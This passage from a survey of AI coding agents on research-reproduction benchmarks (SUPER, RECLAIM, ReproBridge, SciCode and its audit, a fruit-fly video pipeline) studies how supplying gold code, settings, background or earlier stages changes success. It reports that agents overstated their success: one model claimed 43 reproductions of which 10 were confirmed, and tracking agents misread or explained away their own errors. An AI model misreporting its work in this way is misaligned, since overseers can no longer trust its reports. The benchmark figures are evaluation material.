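Deleting a function also removes clues about the others. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed almost as often without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because it could often infer what was needed from the surrounding code. With four missing, it never passed without the paper. Kim and colleagues also gave the agent hand-picked passages from the paper for each function. This did not significantly improve results over access to the whole paper, so finding the right passage was probably not the bottleneck.

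The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs, the agent then produced a program that ran without an error, but the program was correct in only 18.6% of runs. More than a third of these programs therefore gave wrong results.

Even with five attempts, GPT-4o passed at least once only 48.2% of the time. If every function were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been 89%. The failures were evidently concentrated in particular functions that the model repeatedly got wrong.

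### Starting from an expert's earlier steps

Bogin, Yang and colleagues (2024) supplied correct code in a different way in *SUPER*. They hired freelance experts to carry out 45 tasks with little-known research code, such as training a model on a dataset the code did not yet support. The experts worked in notebooks, which split a program into short cells that run one after another, and their solutions average about 14 cells.

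Bogin and colleagues then cut 152 sub-problems from these solutions. For each one, they removed the cells that deal with a particular difficulty, such as a conflict between software versions. They ran the cells that don't depend on the removed ones and asked the agent to reach a nearby goal from there. An expert's work thus replaces the earlier steps that the agent would have to do itself in a full task.

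The best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, scored 16.3% on the full tasks and 46.1% on the sub-problems. The build-up of errors, in which an early mistake spoils everything after it, may not explain all of this 30-point difference, because the sub-problems are easier in several other ways. Their instructions state the remaining difficulty, such as making the code run without a graphics processor, whereas on a full task the agent has to discover this itself. The goal of a sub-problem may be just to get a training script to finish. The agent can also use more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) relative to the work, with a limit of 400,000 on each sub-problem and 600,000 on a full task, although the average full task yields more than three sub-problems.

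Multiplying the sub-problem success rates doesn't explain the full-task score either. If a full task were a chain of 3.4 independent sub-problems, each solved 46.1% of the time, the agent would succeed about 7% of the time, but its actual score is more than twice that. Some repositories are probably easy from start to finish, and SUPER gives partial credit when an agent gets only some of the requested numbers right. The sub-problems are also hand-picked difficulties and may overlap.

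A cleaner test would keep the final goal, the instructions and the remaining budget the same, and change only whether the earlier steps came from the expert or the agent. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, comes closer by supplying gold solutions to the earlier steps of the same problem.

The sub-problem scores are more useful for comparing kinds of difficulty. Agents solved 73% of the sub-problems about running code without a GPU and 61% of those about bugs and similar faults, where they usually had an error message to guide them. They solved only 27% of those about loading and adapting data, which required reading unfamiliar code. Agents often skipped that reading and guessed setting names that didn't exist.

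### Papers sorted by what their authors released

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, by what their authors had made public, without removing any of it. For each paper, the agent must reproduce one result, taken from the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the paper's main claim. The agent receives the paper, whatever the authors released, and a limited amount of computing time. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, checks the agent's logs and files to make sure the result came from an experiment the agent ran.

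| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% | 12% |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so without them the agent has to train the model itself. In the last group, the data are public, but the agent has to write code for the method from the paper's description. The best agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the first two groups and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents of 2026 can do.

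The evidence is stronger for missing code than for missing weights. DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be chance, but its drop from 41% to 27% could be. For the other three agents, the first two groups differ by less than nine points. Three of the four agents even had a higher average score, which includes credit for partial success, when the weights were missing.

More released material also gives an agent more ways to make mistakes. Agents measured the wrong released file or model in 18 of 136 runs when the weights were available, and in 9 of 132 when they were not. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description contradicted the paper.

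Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance. On the most compute-intensive papers, 48 runs used 6.2% of their combined allowance, and only one succeeded. A larger allowance alone would therefore have helped little. The agents stopped with time left for more attempts, sometimes because they wrongly assessed the task as complete. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but the checks confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

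The most common mistake, found in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those 63 runs, 38 were in the group without code. An agent that runs the authors' code has less need for such checks, which may be one reason supplied code helps.

### Controlled and natural substitutions

AutoExperiment changes the supplied code for the same papers, apart from the shift in their mix. RECLAIM compares different papers, so its groups also differ in ways that releasing code does not cause. Researchers who release everything may also write clearer papers or use simpler methods, and papers without code may come disproportionately from certain fields. Before selecting papers, Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the candidates by release status and estimated computing needs, which limits differences in computing needs but not the others. Models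 may also have seen the released code in training, which would raise scores only for papers with released code.

The direct test would be to hide the code of the 34 papers with full releases and rerun the same agents. The drop in scores would measure the value of the code for those papers. Any remaining gap between their scores and those of papers that never had code would reflect other differences between the groups.

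The natural comparison can cover more papers. Kim and colleagues needed papers with well-kept code that other people had already replicated, and ended up with four. Salunkhe and colleagues could include 100 recent papers as a reader would find them. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science? (2026)* reports a similar pattern in another field. Agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of reproductions when they had the original files, and working from the paper alone was much harder.

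However, released code is not guaranteed to reproduce a paper's results. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files were available but did not reproduce the results on their own computers. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. The cause could be the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper.

In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), five people, helped by coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers with released code, all accepted at another conference, ICML 2026. They matched the published number for 70.3% of the results. For 12.7%, missing files, incompatible software or faults in the code prevented a reproduction, and for another 12.5% the experiment ran but gave a different answer. If the RECLAIM papers are similar, even a perfect agent would score well below 100%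 on the group with full releases.

Wang and colleagues then had an agent running on Claude Opus 5 prepare a package for each of the same papers, with repaired code, instructions for installing the right software, scripts to launch each experiment, and a written guide. New agents used either the original code or the package to try to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had been able to confirm.

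| Model | Original code | Prepared package | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |

The package helped the weakest model most and almost closed the gap between the models. On the original code, most of that gap apparently came from differences in how well the models could repair the code and fill in what was missing. These scores are much higher than those in RECLAIM, but they can't be compared directly, because Wang and colleagues used stronger models and left out every result that people could not reproduce.

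An agent made the package, so it wasn't gold either. Across the four models, 813 failures with the original code became successes with the package, but 136 successes became failures, 50 of them on a single paper. In 255 of the 813 cases, the agent with the original code had already reported an acceptable number but the auditing model had rejected its method, so not all the gains came from better numbers.

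In a smaller ablation with Claude Sonnet 5 on 12 of the papers, Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the package one at a time. The full package raised success from 73.9% to 93.0%. Removing the repaired code lowered the score by 5.2 points, the installation instructions by 4.5, the guide by 3.8, and the launch scripts by 3.1. These losses add up to 16.6 points, slightly less than the full gain of 19.1, perhaps because an agent could partly make up for one missing part with the others. Because the agent always had the other parts, the test doesn't show how much the repaired code would have helped on its own.

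*The Last Human-Written Paper (2026)* reports another comparison on the same papers. Agents scored 4.9 points higher on easy tasks and 8.5 points higher on hard ones with a structured package than with the paper and its code repository.

### Correct hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once). Experimenters usually supply them together with code or a plan, so there is little direct evidence of how much the right values alone would help.

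A case from Wang and colleagues comes close. Working from the original code, Claude Opus 5 correctly restored the model design described in a paper but kept the code's batch size of 32. Its errors on two results were 0.153 and 0.505, both too high to count as reproductions. The prepared package identified a version of the code that matched the paper's design and used a batch size of 8 and a slightly lower learning rate. A later attempt with these settings had errors of 0.130 and 0.412, both within the accepted ranges. The settings probably explain most of the improvement, but the package also contained other help, and this is a single paper.

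In *SciReplicate-Bench*, Xiang and colleagues (2025) supplied a wider set of details. They compared papers with their code by hand and gave agents the information that the papers had left out or described differently, including hyperparameters, safeguards against dividing by zero, rules for splitting data and other programming practices. The share of algorithms that DeepSeek-V3 implemented correctly rose from 22% to 47%. GPT-4o mini gained only 5 points, and o3-mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, gained 4. Missing details were clearly a large obstacle for DeepSeek-V3, but the test can't separate the effect of hyperparameters from that of the other details.

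Agents can also fail to apply the right values when they are given them. Every task in SUPER states any hyperparameters the agent needs to match the expert's answer, yet agents solved only 38% of the sub-problems that required editing scripts to set hyperparameters and other details of the experiment. For these older models, much of the difficulty was finding where in the code a setting belonged.

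In ordinary research, an agent can also look for good values itself. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published models on 25 scientific tasks. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind of change for all three agents whose methods they analysed. An agent that tunes well would gain less from gold values, apart from the time saved. In a reproduction, though, tuning can't replace the original settings, because the aim is to repeat the experiment rather than get the best score.

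The correct values can be in doubt. Wang and colleagues had agents compare the 36 papers with their code, and the agents reported 41 hyperparameter contradictions in 26 of the papers. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, while its code uses 0.001 throughout. Wang and colleagues follow the paper in such cases, but the published results may have been produced with the settings in the code. The paper with the mismatched learning rate accounts for 19 of the 136 results that agents reproduced with the original code but not with the package. The learning rate may be the reason, though no run isolates its effect.

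RECLAIM already contains the information needed for a direct test. Salunkhe and colleagues recorded the configuration behind each of the 100 target results but did not show it to the agents. In 46 of the 400 runs, the main failure was running the wrong experiment. Repeating the runs with the configuration supplied and everything else unchanged would show how many of those failures it prevents and whether the agents then reach the published numbers.

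## Supplying scientific background and earlier steps: SciCode and its faulty reference answers

The reproduction experiments varied how much code the agent received along with a paper that explained the science. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of scientific programming problems, lets an experimenter supply or withhold the science itself. It can also supply correct code for the earlier steps of a problem. A 2026 audit found that many of its tests rejected correct programs, so SciCode is also an example of how a faulty oracle or grader distorts a measurement.

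### The two switches

SciCode has 80 problems, mostly drawn from scripts that scientists use in their own research, and 65 of them are for testing. Each problem is a chain of sub-problems, typically three and at most 15, and the model writes a Python function for each sub-problem. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *SciCode*, gives problem 33 as an example. The first function describes the energy of electrons on a honeycomb lattice. The second uses it to calculate the Chern number, a whole number that classifies the material, and the third repeats that calculation for a grid of settings. A sub-problem is solved if its function passes every test, and a problem is solved only if all its sub-problems are solved.

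The first switch adds background text written by scientists to explain the formulas and derivations behind a step. Without it, a model needs scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as programming skill. Tian and colleagues intended the background to provide the knowledge and reasoning, so that the test would mainly measure coding and the ability to follow instructions.

The second switch sets whether the model builds on its own functions, as it normally does, or on gold solutions to the earlier steps. Supplying gold solutions, as SUPER did with the expert's work, keeps errors from building up, so the test measures only the current step.

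The standard setup supplies neither the scientific background nor correct code for earlier steps, and Tian and colleagues consider it closest to how scientists would use a model. The table shows what background added for four of the ten models they tested, all from 2024, when each model built on its own earlier code.

| Model | Sub-problems, no background | Sub-problems, background | Whole problems, no background | Whole problems, background |
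|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 35.4% | 4.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 35.4% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9% | 30.6% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.6% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 4.6% to 12.3% means it solved eight of the 65 problems instead of three. In the later conference version of *SciCode*, OpenAI's o1-preview led the standard setup with 7.7%, or five problems. Tian and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning, since background helped all of them, and that the problems were hard even as coding tasks, since the best model still failed most of them when given background. The second conclusion depends on the tests accepting correct code.

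The results for gold earlier steps are harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues plotted three models' success rates against the number of earlier steps supplied, without background. Success generally rose with more gold steps, apart from a dip at seven, and fell after nine, possibly because the prompts had become very long. But the sub-problems also differ at each point on the curve, so those with nine earlier steps may be easier or harder than those with none for other reasons. Few problems are long enough to provide data for the highest step counts. As with SUPER, a cleaner test would keep the sub-problems the same and change only whether the earlier steps were gold or written by the model.

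### What the audit found

By July 2026 the strongest models had similar scores on SciCode. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the best scored around 60% on sub-problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 56%. Others relied on these scores, including Epoch AI, which republishes them. Either the models were not capable enough at scientific coding to score higher, or something was wrong with the test.

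In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. One was a problem whose description doesn't determine a unique answer, so they left it out of the corrected dataset, *SciCode Verified*. Of the other 262 defects, 192 could cause a correct program to fail, 8 let wrong programs pass, and 62 were neutral, such as spelling mistakes. The 192 affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems and 155 of the 287 sub-problems. Hu and colleagues judged that recognising 150 of the 192 required specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

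The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a convention that the reference solution followed but the prompt never stated. In problem 33, the material has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the prompt didn't specify which band's number to report. Another 33 cases involved an error in the science, such as a wrong sign or formula. In 22 cases the test depended on particular random numbers. One simulation of a helium atom had to reproduce the reference's random sequence, although other sequences lead to the same average energy. In problem 57, a program that found the exact lowest energy of an oscillator, which is 1, failed because the stored answer was about 1.029, from a coarse search.

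These defects had survived three rounds of checking. At least two scientists from the field reviewed each problem, then a scientist from another field reviewed it, and finally GPT-4 attempted it. In the last round, the scientists redesigned numerical tests to stop wrong programs from passing, but most of the defects that Hu and colleagues found made correct programs fail. GPT-4 may also have produced too few correct programs to reveal many such failures.

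### How a correct program failed problem 74

Problem 74 requires a QR factorisation, which expresses a matrix A as the product of two matrices, Q and R. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method computes the factorisation with a series of reflections, each of which zeroes the entries below the diagonal in one column.

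For a small example, take the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (4, 1). One reflection turns the first column into (5, 0) and gives:

- Q with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6)
- R with rows (5, 2) and (0, 1)

R already has the right form, so the program can either stop or apply one more reflection to the bottom-right entry alone. No entries lie below it to clear, so the reflection only changes it from 1 to −1 and reverses the signs in the last column of Q. The two changes cancel in the product. The top-right entry of A is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 without the extra reflection and 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 2 with it.

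In SciCode, a correct program could fail in the following way:

1. The problem text gave a formula for the direction of each reflection but didn't specify how many reflections to apply.
2. The model wrote a program that stopped before the last one. This is a normal choice. Course code from the University of Pisa stops there too, with a comment that continuing is "not wrong" but changes a few signs. The loop in the University of Arkansas' *Householder QR*, a set of lecture notes, ends at the same point.
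3. On the test matrix, the last diagonal entry of the program's R was +1.498.
4. The reference solution had applied the last reflection, so the stored value was −1.498. The test found a difference of about 3 and rejected the program.
5. The sub-problem failed, and so did the whole problem.

Hu and colleagues corrected this defect by stating the convention in the prompt. A test that checked the form of Q and R and that their product was A would have accepted both versions without a change to the prompt. They used that kind of test elsewhere, for instance in problem 31, where many outputs are correct.

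### A defect that looks like a limit of the models

Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems, supplying the scientific background in both cases. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Sub-problems, original | Sub-problems, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
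| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Across all twelve models, sub-problem accuracy rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and whole-problem accuracy rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Whole problems gained more because one faulty test was enough to fail a problem, and only six problems had no such defect. Even so, Seed 2.1 Pro had solved 17 of the original problems, probably because a program sometimes happens to share the reference's convention.

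The ranking also changed. Kimi K3 had the best sub-problem score on the original version but came tenth on the corrected one. The corrected version doesn't separate the models much better on sub-problems, where scores span about 15 points in both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol is only one whole problem ahead of GPT-5.5 because both are now close to the maximum. Most scores also come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

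The corrections changed the prompts as well as the tests, so some of the rise may come from better instructions. Hu and colleagues therefore applied the corrected tests to programs that four of the models had written for the original prompts. GPT-5.5's original programs rose from 160 passes to 200, and its new programs, written from the corrected prompts, reached 273. Better grading alone accounts for 35% of its gain, and for 20% to 27% of the other three models' gains. These shares are slightly too low, because some functions changed format, so old code for them could no longer pass. The rest of each gain reflects both clearer prompts and chance variation between attempts.

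Hu and colleagues maintain that the corrections leave the scientific difficulty unchanged. This is convincing for the sign in problem 74, which nobody could have worked out from the prompt. It is less clear for problem 60, a molecular simulation, where they counted two missing formulas for long-range forces as a defect. Stating the formulas settles which convention to use, but it also gives the model some of the science.

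The clearest example of a false limit comes from five sub-problems. Hu and colleagues did not change the reference code for these, but running it in current software produced different numbers from those stored in 2024. With the new numbers, all four models that they compared in detail went from failing to passing on four of the five. Anyone who saw several strong models fail the same tasks under the old numbers might have concluded that the tasks needed an ability that none of the models had.

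Running the gold solution doesn't reliably expose such defects. In problem 74, the gold solution passes its own test because it follows the same convention as the stored answer. An independently written correct solution is a better check. If several models give the same rejected answer, the reference is worth examining, although models can also share a mistake.

Faulty tests also limit how much headroom an experimenter can measure. On the original version, GPT-5.5 solved 20.3% of whole problems with background, so background could not have added more than 20.3 points even if the model had scored zero without it. On the corrected version, background added 25.0 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the limit on the original version was 17.2 points, and background added 35.9 points on the corrected version.

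Some of the background text was wrong, and the effect depended on whether the stored answer contained the same mistake. In problem 54, the background gave two points for a numerical integration as ±3/5 instead of ±√(3/5). The stored answer used the correct points, so a program that followed the background failed. Errors like this understate how useful correct background would be. In problem 77, a formula for the energy of a simulated fluid left out a division by the volume of the box, and the stored answer had the same error. For a box 10 units wide, the result was a thousand times too large. A model that copied the formula could pass, while one that used the correct formula would fail, which makes background look more useful than it is. Some of the gains that Tian and colleagues measured in 2024 may have come from cases like this.

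### What background adds on the corrected problems

Hu and colleagues also ran five models on the corrected problems without background.

| Model | Whole problems, no background | Whole problems, background | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 78.1% | 31.7 |
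| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 40.6% | 68.8% | 28.2 |

GPT-5.5's gain was 16 of the 64 problems, too many to attribute to chance. Its gain on sub-problems was only 12.5 points, from 82.6% to 95.1%, again because a single failed step makes the whole problem count as failed.

Some of this gain may come from clarifying the question rather than from supplying scientific knowledge. Hu and colleagues' log places the convention missing from problem 74 in the background text. If they added the correction only there, a model without the background still has to guess how many reflections to apply, and a correct program can still fail. The log also places the base of a logarithm in problem 76 in the background, and a different base would again give a different number.

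Hu and colleagues examined 31 sub-problems to find out what else the background did. At least two of the three strongest models in the table had failed each sub-problem without background and passed it with background. Among the failures they attributed to the models, they found that the background helped in four ways.

The background for problem 32, which concerns tiny particles held in place by laser beams, worked through a long derivation that the models could not reliably reproduce. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the laser trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 omitted a shift in the particles' frequencies. The background for problem 69 supplied the missing fact that light bouncing straight back from a material transfers twice its own momentum. The models had not doubled it.

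In Problem 54, by contrast, the models already had the information they needed. The problem statement specified an unusual version of an equation, but all three models used the textbook version instead. Repeating the specified equations in the background, at the step where they had to be programmed, was enough for the models to use the correct version.

In problem 79, a simulation that keeps particles at a constant temperature, the models used the right method but made small coding mistakes, and the background served as a check on the code. For example, they halved a time step that was already a half-step, or reused forces that they should have recalculated.

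So the background supplied knowledge and reasoning, as Tian and colleagues intended, but it also helped with following instructions and coding, the two skills their test was supposed to leave to the model. GPT-5.5's 25-point gain therefore reflects the total effect of the background text and doesn't measure how much science the model lacked. A team that attributed the gain to missing knowledge might build a literature search tool, when a careful code review would recover some of the same points. If the team did both, the gains would partly overlap, so the interaction would tend to be negative.

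Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the 31 cases belong to each kind, so the 25 points can't be divided among them. Their selection may also underrepresent coding mistakes. It requires two models to fail, so it excludes a slip that only one model makes but is more likely to include a failure caused by a fact that few models know. It leaves out sub-problems where background made the results worse.

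They argue that the failures reflect gaps in knowledge rather than noise, because the two DeepSeek models lost more sub-problems without background than the other three models. But the same pattern could arise if weaker programmers benefit more from a text that helps catch coding mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest loss on whole problems.

A control text could separate some of these effects. For each step, the experimenter would repeat the relevant equations from the problem statement without adding science. Any gain over the run without background would come from keeping the model to its instructions, and any further gain with the full background would come from the added content. That content could help with both knowledge and coding, so the experimenter could also ask the model to write down its formulas before programming and have a specialist check them. If the formulas are right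 and the program still fails, the model didn't need the background for its science.

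## Correct inputs in a seven-stage fly-behaviour analysis

Each step of a SciCode problem is a single function. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on much larger stages, which take a specialist days to months to build. The analysis starts from videos of fruit flies and ends with a statistical test. They released its data as *FlyOpto D2D*. The agents did worst on the first stage, but supplying its correct output barely changed the final result.

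### From video to statistical test

The flies come from ten genetic lines. In each line, light changes the activity of a different small group of neurons, and the analysis tests whether this affects how long a walking fly keeps each leg on the ground. There are 44 videos, four of each line and four of control flies. Each video shows about ten flies and contains ten periods of light.

| Stage | What the agent's code must do | Standard for passing |
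|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Find every fly in every frame and keep track of which is which | At least as accurate as an established fly tracker |
| Registration | Find the edge of the arena, convert pixels to millimetres, repair gaps | Within small tolerances of the reference |
| Keypoint tracking | Train a model to locate 21 body points, including the leg tips | Error at most 1.5 times the reference program's |
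| Feature computation | Calculate 16 measures of movement from written definitions | Within small tolerances of the reference |
| Walking classifier | Train a model to recognise walking | At least 95% of the reference program's accuracy |
| Gait segmentation | Decide for each leg and frame whether the leg is on the ground | Agree with the scientists' algorithm at least 95% as well as it agrees with hand labels |
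| Statistical comparison | Test each line against the controls, for slow and fast walking | Every decision about significance correct |

The reference solutions are mostly published programs that fly researchers use, and several stages also have labels made or corrected by hand. When agents kept failing the registration test on the same videos, Horstmann and colleagues investigated and found flipped coordinates in the reference. They also found a bug in the reference code for the movement features, and errors in the feature definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review.

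Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, each attempted the whole analysis three times, with up to 24 hours per attempt. The agents developed their scripts on 12 of the 44 videos, and the experimenters then ran the scripts on all 44. Both agents also attempted each stage as a separate task three times, with correct inputs and a six-hour limit. The table shows how many of the three attempts passed.

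| Stage | Claude Code, stage alone | Claude Code, end to end | Codex, stage alone | Codex, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature computation | 3 | 0* | 3 | 1* |
| Walking classifier | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gait segmentation | 0 | 0* | 0 | 0* |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The experimenters had to supply gold body tracking before they could score the entries marked with an asterisk, because without it the agent's flies didn't correspond to those in the reference.

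### The weakest stage was not the bottleneck

Anyone reading this table would probably start with body tracking, because it comes first, most later stages use its output, and it failed every time by a wide margin. The tracking score is the established tracker's error divided by the agent's, so the end-to-end scores of 0.020 for Claude Code and 0.039 for Codex mean their errors were roughly 50 and 25 times the established tracker's. Tracking still failed under a slightly lower standard.

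The agents struggled with body tracking because they had only the videos and had to judge their own output. For keypoint tracking, they had labelled images and a target error, and every attempt that produced several versions ended with a better one than it started with. Of the eight separate body-tracking attempts that produced several versions, including some with a third agent program, six submitted a worse version than one they had already made. The agents looked at pictures of their results but often misread them or explained the errors away.

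To find out how much the bad tracking mattered, Horstmann and colleagues took the six scripts the agents had written for the whole analysis, replaced the tracker's output with gold trajectories and ran the rest of each script unchanged. Then they supplied gold output for all six stages that precede the statistical comparison. The score is the share of the ten lines for which every decision is correct.

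| Condition | Claude Code: score | Claude Code: passes | Codex: score | Codex: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own earlier stages | 0.467 | 0 of 3 | 0.300 | 0 of 3 |
| Gold body tracking | 0.533 | 0 of 3 | 0.333 | 0 of 3 |
| All earlier stages gold | 0.933 | 2 of 3 | 0.833 | 1 of 3 |
| Final stage as a separate task | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 0.733 | 1 of 3 |

Across the six scripts, gold tracking raised the number of correct lines from 23 of 60 to 26, while gold output from all the earlier stages raised it to 53. So tracking, the stage that does worst on its own test, was not the bottleneck, at least not by itself.

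The starting scores are low, but they still overstate how well the agents found real effects. In twelve end-to-end attempts, the six above and six more with a shorter prompt, the agents found only 1 of 48 real effects. That is four effects per attempt, which implies that four of the ten lines have a real effect. A script that always reported no effect would get the other six lines right and score 0.6, higher than either agent's average with its own tracking or with gold tracking.

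Gold tracking helped so little because other stages were failing too. The final stage requires the times when each leg is on the ground. The gait code computes these times from the keypoints and the walking classifier's output, and it still failed in all six scripts with gold tracking. It had also failed in all six separate attempts, where every input was correct. So a script could start with perfect trajectories and still lose the information in them before the statistics began.

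Suppose two stages of a pipeline always fail and the others always work. Repairing either one alone gains nothing, so each has a headroom of zero. Repairing both, however, would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. An experimenter who corrected one stage at a time would find no bottleneck. This is an extreme form of the interaction in the two-stage project.

A failed stage test doesn't always mean that the stage ruins the final result. The standard for gait segmentation is based on how well the scientists' algorithm matches hand labels, not on how accurate the segmentation must be for the statistics. Codex's three separate attempts at this stage narrowly missed the standard and would all pass if the tolerance were doubled. Conversely, body tracking may matter a good deal once the later stages work. A run with correct outputs supplied for every earlier stage except body tracking would measure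 this, but the experiment doesn't include one.

Gold tracking also seems to have helped one script. Each attempt gets a whole number of lines right out of ten, so the published averages and standard deviations determine the individual results. Claude Code's three scripts got 4, 5 and 5 lines right with their own tracking and 3, 5 and 8 with gold tracking. At least one script therefore gained three lines or more, and at least one lost some. The script with 8 lines right must have found at least two of the four real effects. One of Claude Code's scripts contained a keypoint tracker that passed its test, but the averages aren't enough to tell whether it was the same script. The Codex scripts went from 2, 3 and 4 lines right to 2, 4 and 4.

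The two substitutions are the first and last steps of a ceiling analysis, with four steps missing between them. Adding gold registration, then gold keypoints, and so on would show which stages account for the other 27 lines gained. Repeating the analysis in a different order would show how much each stage's gain depends on the order of substitution. The scripts already exist, so these runs would need computing time but no new work from the agents.

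### Inherited and local failure

A stage can produce a wrong result because its inputs were wrong (an *inherited failure*) or because its own code is bad (a *local failure*). You can't distinguish the two from an end-to-end score, but you can from the comparisons in the last table.

Replacing the agent's own earlier stages with gold ones changes the inputs but not the final-stage code, so the rise measures inherited failure. It is 0.467 for Claude Code and 0.533 for Codex. The last two rows both use correct inputs but differ in whether the agent wrote the code as part of a long project or as a separate task, so a positive gap between them points to worse work on the stage itself. The gap is 0.067 for Claude Code and −0.100 for Codex, meaning that Codex's code from the long project did better.

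Horstmann and colleagues conclude that Claude Code's final stage suffered from both bad inputs and a local failure, and Codex's only from bad inputs. The evidence for Claude Code's local failure is weak, because it consists of two wrong lines in one script. With gold inputs, its scripts got 8, 10 and 10 lines right, compared with 10, 10 and 10 in the separate task. Codex's scripts got 7, 8 and 10 lines right with gold inputs and 3, 9 and 10 in the separate task. Its lower average in the separate task comes from one bad attempt, and three attempts are too few to tell whether the long project affected its final stage.

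The evidence for inherited failure is much stronger. For both agents, the worst result with gold inputs was better than the best result without them.

Local failure is clearer in keypoint tracking. The agents train the keypoint model on a supplied set of labelled images, and the experimenters test it on other images from the same set, so errors in body tracking can't affect its score. The model passed in all six attempts when keypoint tracking was a separate task, but in only one of six within the long project. If the setting made no difference, the seven passes would be split this unevenly by chance less than 2% of the time.

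Some of these failures were formatting errors rather than scientific ones. In the long project, the experimenters couldn't evaluate nearly half of the keypoint and walking models because the models broke the format that the prompt specified. For example, the Codex walking classifiers averaged 1.123 with a standard deviation of 1.946, which fits only two scores of zero and one of about 3.4. The classifier that worked therefore scored well above the 1.167 that Codex averaged in the separate task. A model in the wrong format may still have worked in the agent's own script, which loads it with the agent's own code, so the format errors probably explain more of the low stage scores than of the wrong final answers.

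The agents also did less work on each stage when they ran the whole analysis. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer rounds, and Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used in every separate attempt. They weren't short of time, but Claude Code's end-to-end attempts took 5 hours on average, compared with about 8 hours for its seven separate tasks combined, and Codex's took 1 hour, compared with about 2.4. Both agents wrote less than half as much text and code for the whole analysis as for the seven tasks together.

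Even after a clean comparison with the separate task, some apparent local failures could be ones that would have disappeared if the earlier stages had worked during development. An agent working on the separate task can test its code on correct inputs while writing it. An agent in the long project usually has only the output of its own broken earlier stages, and may not notice a mistake in its statistics because the results look wrong anyway. To check this, the experimenter would have to supply the gold output before the agent writes the final stage, instead of inserting it into a finished script.

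### Supplying a human plan

The agent wrote all the scripts discussed so far from a long prompt. That prompt divided the work into stages as the scientists had, and gave the inputs, outputs and success criteria for each. A short prompt gave the same videos and training labels but only the final question, so the agent had to plan the analysis itself. Comparing the two prompts amounts to an oracle substitution for planning.

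| Agent | Own plan | Scientists' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Codex | 0.233 | 0.300 |

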